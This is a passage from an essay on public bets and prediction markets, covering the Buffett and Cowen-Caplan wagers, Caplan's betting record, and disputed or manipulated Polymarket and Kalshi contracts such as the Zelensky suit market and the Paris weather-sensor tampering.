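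Annan won easily. According to the figures Sale collected for his own bet, the ten hottest years up to 2019 all came after Annan's baseline, and three of the five hottest (2015, 2016 and 2017) fell in his final period.

Mashnich and Bashkirtsev reportedly did not pay. If so, the wording of the bet wasn't the problem, because the terms left hardly anything to interpret. A refusal to pay also doesn't show what the two physicists thought of the result, since a loser may keep the money despite accepting the temperature figures, or pay just to avoid a scene. Annan had little chance of forcing payment because his opponents lived in another country and many courts won't enforce a gambling debt.

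### Buffett and Protégé Partners

The investor Warren Buffett made a much larger bet in which payment did not depend on the loser's goodwill. He claimed that a fund tracking the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would beat a selection of hedge funds, after fees, over the ten years from 2008 through 2017. Protégé Partners, a New York firm that invested in hedge funds, took the other side and chose five funds of funds, each of which spread its clients' money over many hedge funds.

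The two sides registered the bet with Long Bets and put up about $640,000 between them. The money went into a Treasury bond and later into shares of Berkshire Hathaway, Buffett's company. The winner's chosen charity would receive whatever the investment was worth at the end.

Buffett fell behind in the first year, when share prices crashed in 2008 and all five funds lost less than the index. Over the full decade, though, the index fund gained about 126%, while the five funds gained between 3% and 88%. Ted Seides, who had made the bet for Protégé, conceded in May 2017, more than seven months early. The stakes, which had grown to about $2.2 million, went to Girls Inc. of Omaha, a charity in Buffett's home city.

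The losing side had paid its stake ten years before the bet ended, so it owed nothing more when it lost. Investing the stakes also protected them from inflation, which had reduced the value of Sale's $1,000. A fund's return after fees is as easy to look up as a temperature.

Gwern writes in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* that Seides blamed his loss on an "unexpected" performance by the S&P 500 that was about average by historical standards. The result did depend partly on the market as well as on fees and skill, because a big rise in share prices favours an index fund over hedge funds, which usually hold a smaller proportion of shares. But anyone who bets against the S&P 500 for ten years has to allow for average performance.

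### Paying, accepting and revising

These losers show that a bettor can commit separately to paying, to accepting the ruling, and to revising the view that led to the bet.

| Loser | Paid? | Accepted the ruling? | Revised the view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich, 1990 | Yes | Yes | Not at the time |
| Ellsaesser | Yes | Yes | No, by his own account |
| Sale | Agreed to after about a year | Refused, then conceded | No sign of it |
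| Mashnich and Bashkirtsev | Reportedly not | Unclear | Unclear |
| Seides | Yes, in advance | Yes, and early | Blamed the market |

Escrow secures payment if it holds money and someone can tell the holder whom to pay. If Patrick had held $2,000 in cash, with written authority to give it to the winner he named, Sale's refusal would not have stopped the payment. Without that authority, a refusal can cause a deadlock in which neither side gets its stake back.

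A named adjudicator guarantees a ruling but cannot make the loser agree with it. Sale rejected the result even though he had agreed to let Patrick decide, and Patrick knew both men and gave Sale the benefit of several doubts. Naming the adjudicator in 1995 might have helped a little, because Patrick could have asked what "close" meant while neither man knew whom the answer would favour. Unambiguous indicators seem to help losers accept a result more than good judges do, since Ellsaesser and Seides had no wording to argue over.

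Publicity puts pressure on losers to pay. It may have worked on Sale, who conceded a year after *Wired* reported that he was refusing to. The pressure is weaker when the loser's colleagues and neighbours never hear of the bet. Publishing a bet also preserves its terms, which matters when even the winner misremembers them after seven years. For decades, staff at Bell Labs, an American research centre, wrote their wagers in a book. When it disappeared in 1990, the records of the earlier bets were lost because nobody had made a copy.

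Getting people to change their minds is the hardest of the three. Kelly claimed in 2002 that public bets force people to refine their beliefs, because their reputations are at stake. But concern for reputation can also make people refuse to change their minds. One critic of technology called Sale's book "the bible for our movement", and Sale would have disappointed such readers if he had announced that industrial civilisation was sturdier than he had thought. Kelly was no more willing to change his mind. When defending his side of the bet, he conceded that Sale's environmental prediction was half-true, but he was still "so certain" of people's capacity to keep improving that he offered to double the stakes before he knew who had won.

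Bettors can write down beforehand how far each result would change their beliefs, although no one can enforce the change. Ellsaesser, for example, could have signed a note saying that he thought Hansen's view was 10% likely to be right, and that he would raise this to 25% if Hansen won. He could still have said that losing had not changed his opinion, but anyone with a copy of the note could have asked him why.

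## The unemployment bet won on its terms and still disputed

Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan, economists at George Mason University, bet on whether American unemployment would recover from the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Cowen lost in February 2016. Unlike Kirkpatrick Sale, who disputed the ruling when he lost his bet on collapse, Cowen conceded at once and said he would gladly pay, disputing only what the result meant.

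### What each man risked

Caplan published the terms on Econlib (2013) that September, although some later accounts date the bet to 2014. If the US unemployment rate fell below 5% before September 1, 2033, Cowen would immediately owe Caplan $10. Otherwise Caplan would owe Cowen $1 on that date. Caplan said these absurdly low stakes were the highest Cowen would accept.

Cowen risked $10 to win $1, so he needed a 10/11 chance of winning (about 91%) to break even on average, while Caplan needed only about 9%.

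The underlying dispute was about why so many people were out of work. The cyclical view is that people lose their jobs in a recession because spending falls, and find work again as it recovers. The structural view is that something more lasting has changed, such as the skills employers want, so a recovery in spending won't bring all the jobs back. Cowen leaned towards the structural view. Caplan relied on the unemployment figures since 1948. In his reading, the rate fell by about one percentage point a year after each peak. It had peaked at 10% around January 2010, so he expected 5% by January 2015.

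It took a year longer. The unemployment rate stayed at 5.0% for months before falling to 4.9% in January 2016, and Caplan claimed victory on Econlib (2016). A reader there noticed that Caplan's graph appeared to show unemployment at or above 5% from 1974 to 1997. Caplan's rule predicts how fast unemployment falls but not where it stops, and in those years it did not fall low enough for him to win a bet like this one.

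The terms also lacked a rule for revised figures and a minimum time the rate had to stay below 5%. Cowen didn't use either gap to avoid paying, and both stopped mattering when the rate fell to 3.5% in late 2019.

How much the result should change anyone's mind depends on whether Cowen meant his odds. If Caplan gave himself a 75% chance of winning and Cowen gave him 9%, the likelihood ratio is about 8 to 1 in Caplan's favour. A more cautious believer in structural unemployment might have given Caplan 40%, which would make the ratio less than 2 to 1. The bet therefore tested Cowen's confidence better than it tested the structural view, and even his confidence is hard to judge from a $10 stake.

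### Falling unemployment without new jobs

American statisticians count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. Workers on temporary layoff count even if they haven't looked. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone employed or unemployed. Someone who gives up looking drops out of both numbers.

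If a town has 1,000 adults, of whom 600 have jobs and 50 are looking for one, its unemployment rate is 50/650, or 7.7%. If 20 of the 50 stop looking, the rate falls to 30/630, or 4.8%, and Caplan would win his bet even though nobody had found work. The employment-to-population ratio, which is the share of all adults who have jobs, stays at 60%.

Something like this happened on a smaller scale between the bet and its settlement. From August 2013 to January 2016, the unemployment rate fell from 7.3% to 4.9%, while the employment ratio rose only from 58.6% to 59.6%. The share of adults in the labour force fell from 63.2% to 62.7%. If it had stayed at 63.2% with the same number of people in work, unemployment in January 2016 would have been 5.7%, and Caplan would not yet have won.

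But many of the people who left the labour force were baby boomers who had retired, so economists often look only at people aged 25 to 54. The share of this group with jobs rose from about 76% to about 78% over the same period, still below the pre-recession level of about 80%. Cowen fairly called this a partial recovery in *The employment to population ratio, revisited* (Marginal Revolution, 2016).

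### An objection Cowen could have made in 2013

Cowen admitted that he had stressed unemployment at the expense of other indicators, and said he should have listened to the economist Paul Krugman. In 2012 Krugman had called the employment ratio for people aged 25 to 54 his favourite gauge of the jobs picture, because workers dropping out of the labour force could distort the unemployment rate. Quiggin (2012), in *My bet with Bryan Caplan*, also called the employment ratio the more relevant measure and saw no sign of recovery in it. On the day Caplan announced the bet with Cowen, a reader suggested betting on labour force participation instead. The objection was available when Cowen agreed to the terms, and he could have asked for a different or additional indicator.

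John Quiggin, an Australian economist, had handled the same problem better in his own bet with Caplan. Caplan would win $100 if unemployment from 2009 to 2018 averaged at least 1.5 percentage points higher in 15 European Union countries than in the United States. Quiggin (2009), in *Bet with Bryan Caplan*, said at the outset that America's larger prison population hid a similar gap in joblessness, so he would read the bet as comparing unemployment and imprisonment combined. Caplan disagreed with that reading, but they signed anyway. After winning, Caplan argued in Bet On It's *I Win My European Unemployment Bet* that prisoners who did not want to work would not have counted as unemployed even if free. The two still disagreed, but Quiggin had stated his reading before the bet, so it was not an excuse invented after he lost.

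Caplan's "Bettor's Oath", reprinted in Metaculus' *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (2024), requires bettors to state their reservations when they make the bet and never to protest afterwards that they were "really right".

Cowen wrote "I feel I'm the one who won the bet", on the grounds that only he had admitted what he got wrong. He also argued that betting is a bad way to handle ideas, because it locks people into positions, makes them root for an outcome and puts the winner in a celebratory mood. Caplan replied on Econlib that rooting does no harm if neither side can change the outcome, and that stating a position clearly makes it harder for a bettor to ignore being wrong. He granted that there were broader questions than the one they had bet on, but thought Cowen was changing the subject.

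The economist Noah Smith sided with Caplan in Noahpinion's *Yes, the cyclicalists really won the bet* (2016). Later figures support his view. By January 2020, the employment ratio for people aged 25 to 54 was back above 80%, so the indicator Cowen preferred had also moved in Caplan's favor, about four years after the unemployment rate they had bet on.

### Britain leaves the European Union a month late

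Caplan also bet against Mark Steyn, a conservative commentator, and this time the winner said he had been lucky. In his book *America Alone*, Steyn cited a forecast that the European Union would collapse by 2020 and called that date "rather cautious". In 2008 Caplan offered him a $100 bet at even odds. Steyn would win if any member country that had more than 10 million people in 2007 officially withdrew before January 1, 2020. Steyn accepted, and so did David Henderson, an economist who wrote for the same blog as Caplan.

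Steyn declared victory in June 2016, when Britain voted to leave. Caplan (2016) now expected to lose but pointed out that Britain was still a member. He said he would pay as soon as Parliament voted for unilateral exit or the EU removed Britain, which was looser than the bet's wording, "officially withdraws". In March 2017 Parliament authorised the government to give notice of withdrawal, and Steyn could have argued that this met the new wording. By then Caplan had returned to the original terms, writing on Econlib that he would pay when Britain officially left "and not a minute before". He was right to, since Steyn had accepted those terms, but his paraphrase had given Steyn a second version to argue from.

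Britain left the European Union on January 31, 2020. Caplan wrote on Econlib (2020), "I clearly got lucky," though he also thought he had been unlucky that Britain held a referendum at all.

One of his readers called the result a draw in spirit. Another replied on Bet On It that a loss would have been on a technicality, because the two men had disagreed about whether the EU would collapse, and one country's departure only stood in for that. The second reader had the better argument about the original claim, because Steyn had predicted a collapse and the other 27 members were all still in the union in January 2020.

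The bet was badly placed to show this. Suppose someone who thought the EU was fragile gave a large country a 60% chance of leaving before 2020, and someone who thought it was stable gave 10%. No departure favours the stable view by 0.90/0.40, or 2.25 to 1. If the deadline had been February 1, 2020, both would have given almost the same probabilities, but Britain's departure would have favoured the fragile view by 6 to 1. Neither theory gave a reason to expect a departure in January 2020 in particular, so an observer should give the official result little weight and look at what happened to the whole union.

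Caplan also admitted a drawback of betting that he had played down after beating Cowen. He said he had spent far too much of the previous two years wondering whether he could save his perfect record and checking a website that tracks betting odds. This is close to the rooting Cowen had complained about.

### Many small questions instead of one

In his 2016 essay *This is how to settle public debates*, Philip Tetlock uses the unemployment bet as an example of what usually goes wrong. Clear terms produced a clear winner, yet Tetlock says the wager "settled absolutely nothing". He is right that one number could not settle a complicated argument, but his verdict is too harsh, since Cowen had given odds of 10 to 1 and lost within three years.

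Tetlock's remedy is for the two sides to agree in advance on many small, precise questions that each bear on the dispute. Cowen and Caplan, for example, should have added the employment ratio and other indicators that both considered diagnostic. Split results would then suggest that neither side fully understood the situation, which Tetlock considers an advantage if the aim is to learn. He also recommends a neutral arbiter, such as a think tank, to help the parties agree.

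The table below shows an example of such a cluster of questions for Cowen and Caplan. Neither man proposed it, the probabilities are invented, and the thresholds benefit from hindsight. Each question covers either 2019 or the average yearly change from 2013 to 2019, and the results are approximate.

| Question | Chance of "yes" on the cyclical view | Chance of "yes" on the structural view | Result | Likelihood ratio |
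|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment below 5% | 80% | 20% | Yes (3.7%) | 4 to 1, cyclical |
| At least 79% of people aged 25–54 in work | 70% | 20% | Yes (80%) | 3.5 to 1, cyclical |
| Under 25% of the unemployed out of work for 27 weeks or more | 75% | 30% | Yes (21%) | 2.5 to 1, cyclical |
| Hourly pay up at least 1.5% a year after inflation | 50% | 20% | No (1%) | 1.6 to 1, structural |
| Output per hour of work up at least 2% a year | 40% | 20% | No (just over 1%) | 1.3 to 1, structural |

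With equal stakes at even odds on each question, Caplan would win three bets and lose two. The five results aren't independent, because a strong recovery improves the first three together. Treating them as independent would give a combined ratio of about 16 to 1 for the cyclical view, which would make an undecided observer 94% confident in it. Counting the first three as a single piece of evidence worth 4 to 1 reduces the combined ratio to about 1.9 to 1, or 65% confidence. The right figure is somewhere between the two.

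How the results split matters as much as the total. Jobs came back, as the cyclical view predicted, but pay and productivity grew slowly. This is roughly what Cowen meant in 2016 when he wrote that anyone optimistic about the labour market should be more pessimistic about productivity. An observer could conclude from this pattern, but not from Caplan's win alone, that the recession's job losses were mostly temporary and that some other, longer-lasting problem was holding back growth.

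Caplan could have collected his $10 even if the other answers had reversed the verdict. If unemployment had fallen below 5% and the other four answers had all been "no", the same probabilities would favour the structural view by about 4 to 1, again treating the results as independent.

Bettors who use a cluster of questions still have to agree on indicators. Simon and Ehrlich had fifteen questions to consider in 1995, and they disagreed about whether most of them were relevant. Tetlock partly blames personal antipathy for their failure to make a second bet, but a friendlier pair with the same theories would also have argued over cropland. A cluster works best for people like Cowen and Caplan, who could probably have agreed that the employment ratio mattered.

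One of Caplan's readers pointed out that two people may disagree about what the central bank will do as well as about how the economy would respond. Even with extra indicators, the winner of an ordinary bet may have had the better model of the economy or only the better guess about policy. The parties could separate the two with a conditional bet, which they would cancel if the central bank didn't adopt a given policy.

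### What a long record of wins reveals

Caplan accepts that one bet shows little. On Econlib (2017), when he had won 14 out of 14 bets, he compared a single bet to a tennis match and a betting record to a tennis ranking. The weaker player may win a match by luck, but he argued that someone who wins consistently against any challenger does it by skill. He thinks the public needs such rankings to decide whom to listen to, because nobody has time to follow every pundit's arguments.

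By Caplan's own count, his record had grown to 23 wins and no losses by January 2022 (Econlib, *I Win My Education Bet with David Henderson*, 2022). In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett, who had just made a bet with him about AI, put it at 24 wins in a row (Barnett, *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*).

If those 24 bets had been coin tosses, the odds against winning them all would have been about 17 million to one. But Caplan may have chosen bets he was likely to win. With an 80% chance of winning each bet, he would win all 24 about once in 200 tries. With a 90% chance on each, the probability of winning them all rises to 8%, and with 95% it rises to 29%. So the record is good evidence that most of his bets were safer than they looked to his opponents. Not all of them were close to certain, though. In *Quiggin Takes My Euro-Bet*, Caplan put his chance of winning that bet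 at about 60%.

A count of wins also ignores the odds. Caplan risked $1 to win $10 from Cowen, and $100 to win $50 from a friend who thought Elizabeth Warren might become president. He needed a 9% chance of winning to break even on the first bet and a 67% chance on the second, yet each counts as one win. Someone who won two of ten bets like the first would gain $12, while someone who won six of ten like the second would lose $100.

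Another of Caplan's readers argued that a bettor who never loses is being too cautious. If every bet is for the same amount at even odds, 50 wins and 10 losses earn twice as much as 20 wins and no losses.

The choice of opponents matters too. The commentator Richard Hanania wrote on Econlib that Caplan was picking his opponents, and that winning at even odds is less impressive if you search online for the dumbest predictions. One bet in the inventory Caplan (2016) published fits this description. The columnist Steve Pearlstein bet Caplan $50 at even odds that Ted Cruz would win the Republican presidential nomination. After Cruz lost, a reader of Econlib (2016) asked why anyone would take those terms when a prediction market offered 10 to 1. If the reader's figure was right, the market odds implied that Caplan had about a 91% chance of winning, and he needed only a 50% chance to break even.

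The economist Scott Sumner thinks Caplan usually takes the side a betting market would take. In *Why I Think I Win My Bets*, Caplan replies that this explains nothing when no such market exists, because he still has to estimate its price. He says he makes that estimate by starting from long-run averages, treating the latest news as a distraction, and looking for people who take their own exaggerations literally. Sumner was still impressed, and guessed that he himself would have won about 16 of Caplan's first 20 bets.

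Cowen sets a much higher standard. According to Caplan (Econlib, 2021), Cowen asks why anyone with such foresight doesn't own a successful hedge fund. Caplan replies that market prices may already reflect his view. Someone who correctly expects unemployment to fall to 4% can't profit by buying shares whose prices already account for that fall, but can profit by betting against a person who disagrees.

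This is a good answer to the hedge fund question, because a person can know something true without knowing more than the market does. It also limits what the record proves. Caplan's wins against Steyn and Pearlstein show that he was more reliable than they were, which may be what a newspaper reader choosing between pundits wants to know. They don't show that anyone should prefer his opinion to a market price or an expert's view.

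A commenter on the same post proposed a fairer test, in which Caplan would publish 50 or 100 forecasts with probabilities each January and score them a year later. He would need no opponents and would get no credit for finding foolish ones. A perfect record would count against him, because forecasts of 60% should come true only about 60% of the time.

Another reader, who had worked at a hedge fund, warned that betting on the status quo brings small, steady gains until one loss wipes them out. Caplan's stakes are too small for that, but one loss would end his perfect record. Henderson lost a bet with him that college enrolment would fall by more than 10% by 2019. Henderson (2022), in *I Lose a Bet with Bryan Caplan*, noted that he might have won because of pandemic closures if the bet had run slightly longer, and Caplan agreed.

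Caplan has said he will almost surely lose a bet eventually, and the most likely one is his bet on the climate. He wins it only if the average global temperature for 2015–2029 is no more than 0.05°C above the average for 2000–2014. In 2025 the forecasting market *Will Bryan Caplan win bet that global temperature will not rise* put his chance at 5%. One of his readers complained that Caplan already seemed to think he was right in spirit. If so, he is making the excuse his oath forbids.

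## Prediction-market contracts that were gamed or disputed

Bryan Caplan knows who he is betting against. On a prediction market, where people trade bets on future events, the other side may be anyone, including someone who can cause the event, alter the record of it or vote on who won the bet.

### How a contract pays and who rules on it

A "yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. According to HR NEWS's *Betting on the Ballot* (2026), people conventionally read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. Ignoring fees, a buyer at that price would break even on average if the true chance were 60%. A contract on Donald Trump winning every swing state cost 26 cents a few days before the 2024 election (Fortune, 2024). He won them all, so buyers at that price made 74 cents per contract.

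Kalshi, one of the two best-known exchanges, rules on disputes over its own contracts. Staff at Polymarket, the other, did the same until early 2022, when the company began sending disputes to an outside service called UMA, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. Polymarket made the change when it settled a case with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American regulator.

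Anyone can propose a result on Polymarket by putting up a $750 bond, and anyone else can challenge it (cryptonewz, 2025). If they still disagree, the holders of UMA's digital tokens vote. People with more tokens have more votes, and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty. UMA says the penalty pushes voters towards the correct answer, but that works only if voters expect one another to choose it. A holder who thinks "yes" is right but expects most tokens to go to "no" has a financial reason to vote "no".

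### A suit, a sale and a chicken nugget

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, is known for his military-style clothes. In 2025, Polymarket users could bet on whether he would wear a suit before July. Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces the rules, which required an authentic photograph or video of him "wearing a suit", taken and released between May 22 and June 30. They left the decision to a "consensus of credible reporting" and did not define a suit.

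Polymarket traders bet on whether Zelensky would wear a suit. In late June he went to a NATO summit in a tailored jacket and a buttoned shirt. A community-run Polymarket account posted that he had worn a suit, according to 404 Media's *Polymarket Gamblers Go to War Over Whether Zelenskyy Wore a Suit*. Someone proposed resolving the contract "yes", others challenged the proposal, and the token holders voted. In the final dispute "no" received 93.25% of the vote and "yes" 5.44%, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*. The contract resolved "no" on July 8, after traders had exchanged $242 million.

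That sum overstates what the losers lost, because it counts a contract again each time someone resells it. Fortune's investigation also estimated in 2024 that a third or more of Polymarket's bets were wash trades, in which one person secretly takes both sides.

Losing traders argued that many reputable outlets had called Zelenskyy's outfit a suit. The other side could cite UMA's ruling in May that a similar outfit was not one, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. If the press coverage was as uniform as the losing traders claimed, they had the better reading of the rules, which required voters to follow the reporting rather than judge the outfit themselves. The lopsided vote doesn't show otherwise, because the May ruling and the penalty for voting against the majority both gave UMA token holders a reason to vote for the outcome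 they expected to win.

Translation added to the confusion. In February Zelensky had said he would wear a *kostium* after the war. Polymarket Guide's *Market Overview* notes that the Ukrainian word covers uniforms and coordinated outfits as well as business suits.

The contract could have defined a suit as a lapelled jacket and trousers of the same cloth. A judge could then have decided from a photograph, but the definition might have excluded an outfit that every newspaper called a suit. Longer rules also make people who read only the title more likely to misunderstand the bet.

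A 2026 dispute was about whether news of a sale had to be public before a contract's deadline. Polymarket had a contract on whether Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin, would sell any by May 31. On June 1, Strategy disclosed that it had sold some during the previous week. Trading was still open, so Hunter Guo, a London student, bought thousands of "yes" contracts. Polymarket then said in a note that news of the sale had to be out by 11:59 p.m. on May 31, and Guo lost $35,000. Mint's *How a student’s surefire bet on Polymarket went to zero* reports that 1,838 accounts had bet a total of $3.8 million on "yes".

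Guo replied that the rule was about when the company sold, not when anyone found out. Experienced traders defended the ruling because Polymarket had ignored late information before, and because a contract that always admits new evidence may never settle. A cutoff for evidence is sensible, but people need to know about it before they buy. The suit contract had one, since it required the images to be "taken and released" in time. The Strategy contract could have set two dates, one for the sale and another a month later for news of it, though this would have delayed all payouts by a month.

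In June 2026 the CFTC proposed new rules for prediction markets that listed "settlement ambiguity" as a possible reason to prohibit a contract. Such a rule might have stopped the suit contract, but a strict version would also block contracts on important questions that are hard to define, such as whether a ceasefire has held.

Large sums give people a reason to fight over ambiguous wording, but they don't create the ambiguity. In 2016, Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether a restaurant would "regularly" sell cultured meat for under $100 by the end of 2021. The word "regularly" was ambiguous even without a crowd of traders betting on it.

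On December 19, 2020, a private members' club in Singapore sold nuggets that were about 70% cultured chicken. Two dishes cost about US$17, so the price and the main ingredient met the terms of the bet. By October 2021 the club had stopped selling the nuggets because of production delays, though it hoped to bring them back by the end of the year, according to *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic*. Gil explains that it was unclear whether sales had to be regular as the deadline approached or at any time before it. The nuggets had come off the menu too soon to meet the first reading, but they might have met the second if a members' club is a restaurant and a few months of sales are regular. The two bettors needed an arbiter to define the terms.

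A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), avoided most of this trouble. Its title omitted "regularly", the word that had caused the problem, and it resolved "yes" on the day of the first sale. It was also less informative about the industry, because a company can serve one plate of chicken at a loss for publicity, which "regularly" was meant to exclude.

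### Changing the event

On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had bet on whether he and his colleagues would say those words. Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) calls such contracts "mention markets" and puts the bets at $84,000. About $81,000 was on Kalshi and $4,000 on Polymarket, according to DeFi Rate's *Coinbase CEO Says Earnings-Call Stunt Was ‘Fun’ After Triggering Prediction Markets*.

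Settling the bets required no interpretation, because Armstrong said the words during the Coinbase call. He also explained on the call that he had been following the market. The objection is that one person could decide the result just by speaking. A trader who had studied every earlier call could still lose because Armstrong made a joke, and someone less open than Armstrong could have bought the contracts first.

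Gil describes a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. The count was the number of tweets on his account at the end of the week minus the number at the start. During a live stream, somebody tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and promised more if he deleted tweets. He deleted many, which lowered the count without changing how often he had tweeted, and at least one trader made $30,000.

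Exchanges can reduce manipulation by refusing contracts on outcomes that one person controls, but that would exclude many events worth forecasting, such as a pardon or an invasion. They can instead limit each trader's stake to make interference unprofitable. But a low limit also gives honest traders less reason to do research, and anonymous traders can get around it by opening several accounts.

Prices might also influence events by themselves, for example by convincing donors that a candidate can't win. In August 2026 Angie Nixon won Florida's Democratic primary for the US Senate after Kalshi gave her about a 5% chance. A study of 645 primaries by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, found that underdogs in competitive races won about 30% more often than the prices implied, according to HR NEWS. At that rate, candidates priced at 20% would win 26% of the time. This suggests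 that underdogs were priced too low, but it is poor evidence that the prices discouraged their supporters, since that would make underdogs win less often.

### Changing the record

In April 2026, Polymarket was settling bets on the daily high in Paris with readings from one weather station at Charles de Gaulle Airport. On April 15, the temperature there reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and began to fall. It then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity plunged, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). No other station in the area recorded this jump. A similar one had occurred on the evening of April 6.

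One trader staked $119 on April 15 and made $21,398, according to NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). At those odds, a bet breaks even if it has about a 0.6% chance of winning. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports an earlier payout of $14,000 after the April 6 reading. Traders had put roughly $1.4 million into the contracts for the two days. The French weather service complained to the airport police of tampering. People on weather forums suggested that a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer had been used, but in April nobody had confirmed the cause.

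Gil links this kind of failure to Goodhart's law, often stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sensor had been a good guide to the temperature in Paris while its main users were pilots and air traffic controllers, who wanted it to be accurate. The bets gave other people a reason to want false readings. A false reading could also have endangered aircraft, so people who had never bet bore part of the risk.

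Polymarket switched to the station at another airport, Le Bourget, on April 19, but a single thermometer still decided each bet. Using the median of several stations would help more. Suppose five stations record highs of 18, 18, 19, 19 and 19 degrees, and someone heats the first one to 23. The mean rises from 18.6 to 19.6, which could change the winner, but the median stays at 19. The exchange could also wait for the weather service to check its data. These changes would delay payouts, and the contract would no longer have one public number that anyone can look up.

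Bets on the war in Ukraine depend on records that are harder to check. In November 2025 Polymarket had nearly 100 such contracts, with almost $100 million at stake, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian war tracking project DeepState accuses crypto prediction platform Polymarket* (2025). One was a bet on whether Russia would capture the town of Myrnohrad by November 15. Polymarket relied on the online map of the Institute for the Study of War, a research group in Washington.

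A map of the Ukraine war briefly showed a Russian advance to a key intersection in Myrnohrad. A Polymarket contract paid "yes" although Ukrainian troops were still fighting for the town, and the advance was gone from the map by morning. Traders had bet $1.3 million, and some winners made as much as 33,000%, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout*. To make that much, they must have bought at about 0.3 cents for each $1 payout.

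The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) apologises for an "unauthorized and unapproved edit" but gives no motive. A day later the institute took a researcher's name off its maps and website. A source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired him, which the institute did not confirm. The timing of the edit is suspicious, but sources disagree about when it was made. The institute dates it to the night of November 15–16, Eastern time, whereas 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting* says the map showed the capture before 10:48 UTC on November 15.

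The institute has since added a note that marks when each day's map is final. A contract that counts only final maps would have ignored this edit but settled a few hours later. Several war contracts name a map by the Ukrainian group DeepState as a backup, according to CryptoSlate's *How Polymarket war betting is putting civilians at risk*. A backup helps if the first map goes offline, but not if the first map is wrong. Requiring both maps to agree would protect traders from one dishonest editor, but it could delay confirmation of a real capture for days because the two groups judge control differently.

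The institute says it "strenuously objects" to people using its maps for betting, and DeepState has also objected. An Israeli journalist has said that Polymarket users pressed him to change a story about missile strikes. Using a reporter's account to settle a large bet can therefore expose the reporter to pressure and make the record less reliable.

A contract that relies only on an official source can resolve "no" even when the event happened, if the source doesn't confirm it. A contract on the exchange TradeSports about whether North Korea would launch a missile required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched one, but the department would not comment on where the missile went, so the contract resolved "no". Gil points out that the forecasts were still useful, because traders had been predicting the launch and not the department's confirmation.

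### Swaying the adjudicator

In March 2025 Polymarket had a contract on whether Ukraine would agree to Trump's proposed minerals deal. Traders had spent $7 million on it. No agreement existed, but somebody proposed resolving the contract as "yes". A large holder of UMA tokens then voted heavily for "yes" in the dispute, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*. Polymarket admitted that the contract had resolved too soon, but it let the result stand and refused refunds.

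The voting rules make such suspicions hard to dismiss. The Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of the voters active on UMA over the previous year to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the answer in more than 300 disputes, nearly one in five. In most disputes, ten digital wallets cast more than half the votes.

The penalty for voting with the minority is a weak defence. Suppose a voter owns contracts that pay $500,000 if the vote result is "yes" and nothing if it is "no". If the penalty is $5,000, voting "yes" is profitable on average whenever it raises the chance of that result by more than one percentage point, even if the voter believes the true answer is "no".

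The foundation behind UMA told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few traders who had lost money. Polymarket said only 0.2% of its contracts went to a vote. Both points are relevant, because losing traders have a motive to complain and few contracts are disputed. But a dishonest voter would be most interested in the few that are unclear enough to dispute.

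In April 2026, a group of token holders who pool their tokens dismissed a voter known as Scout from its voting committee. Scout has admitted betting on disputes in which he also voted, but denied trying to bring about plainly wrong rulings. He argued that people with nothing at stake spend "five minutes max" on research. He may be right that having a stake makes voters do more research, but they can use that research to justify the answer that pays them as well as to find the truth.

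Polymarket could bar anyone with money on a contract from voting on it, but to enforce that it would have to identify the voters, most of whom are anonymous. It could also go back to making the rulings itself, as Kalshi does. A single trusted judge, such as the one in Kelly and Sale's bet, is easier to hold responsible, but traders depend on that judge's interpretation of the contract.

Kalshi's rulings have caused disputes too. In January 2026, after American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Kalshi listed the question "Who will officially lead Venezuela on June 1?" For months, most traders favoured Delcy Rodríguez, the interim president. Maduro was in jail in New York, but on April 15 Kalshi announced that he would have won if the contract had ended that day, because Venezuelan institutions still recognised him as the constitutional president. The price of Maduro contracts surged.

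A trader had pointed out the ambiguity to Kalshi's staff in March, a day after telling other users that he might have found "a serious mispricing opportunity". A Kalshi spokeswoman, quoted in Mint, said that traders can't exploit such reports because they can't predict how the exchange will rule. That answer is only partly convincing, since someone who buys at a very low price can profit on average even if a favorable ruling is unlikely. A fair rule would stop trading while staff consider a question, then offer refunds if the answer changes what most people thought they had bought. Those refunds would, however, take winnings away from people who had read the original rules correctly.

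### Trading on private knowledge

Shortly before American forces captured Maduro, an anonymous trader bet about $32,000 on his removal. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten put the winnings at over $400,000, which implies an average price of about 7 cents. Kennedy and colleagues mention another trader, who made nearly $1 million over two years by correctly predicting American and Israeli military action against Iran. A lucky guess can look like inside knowledge, but luck becomes a less likely explanation with each success.

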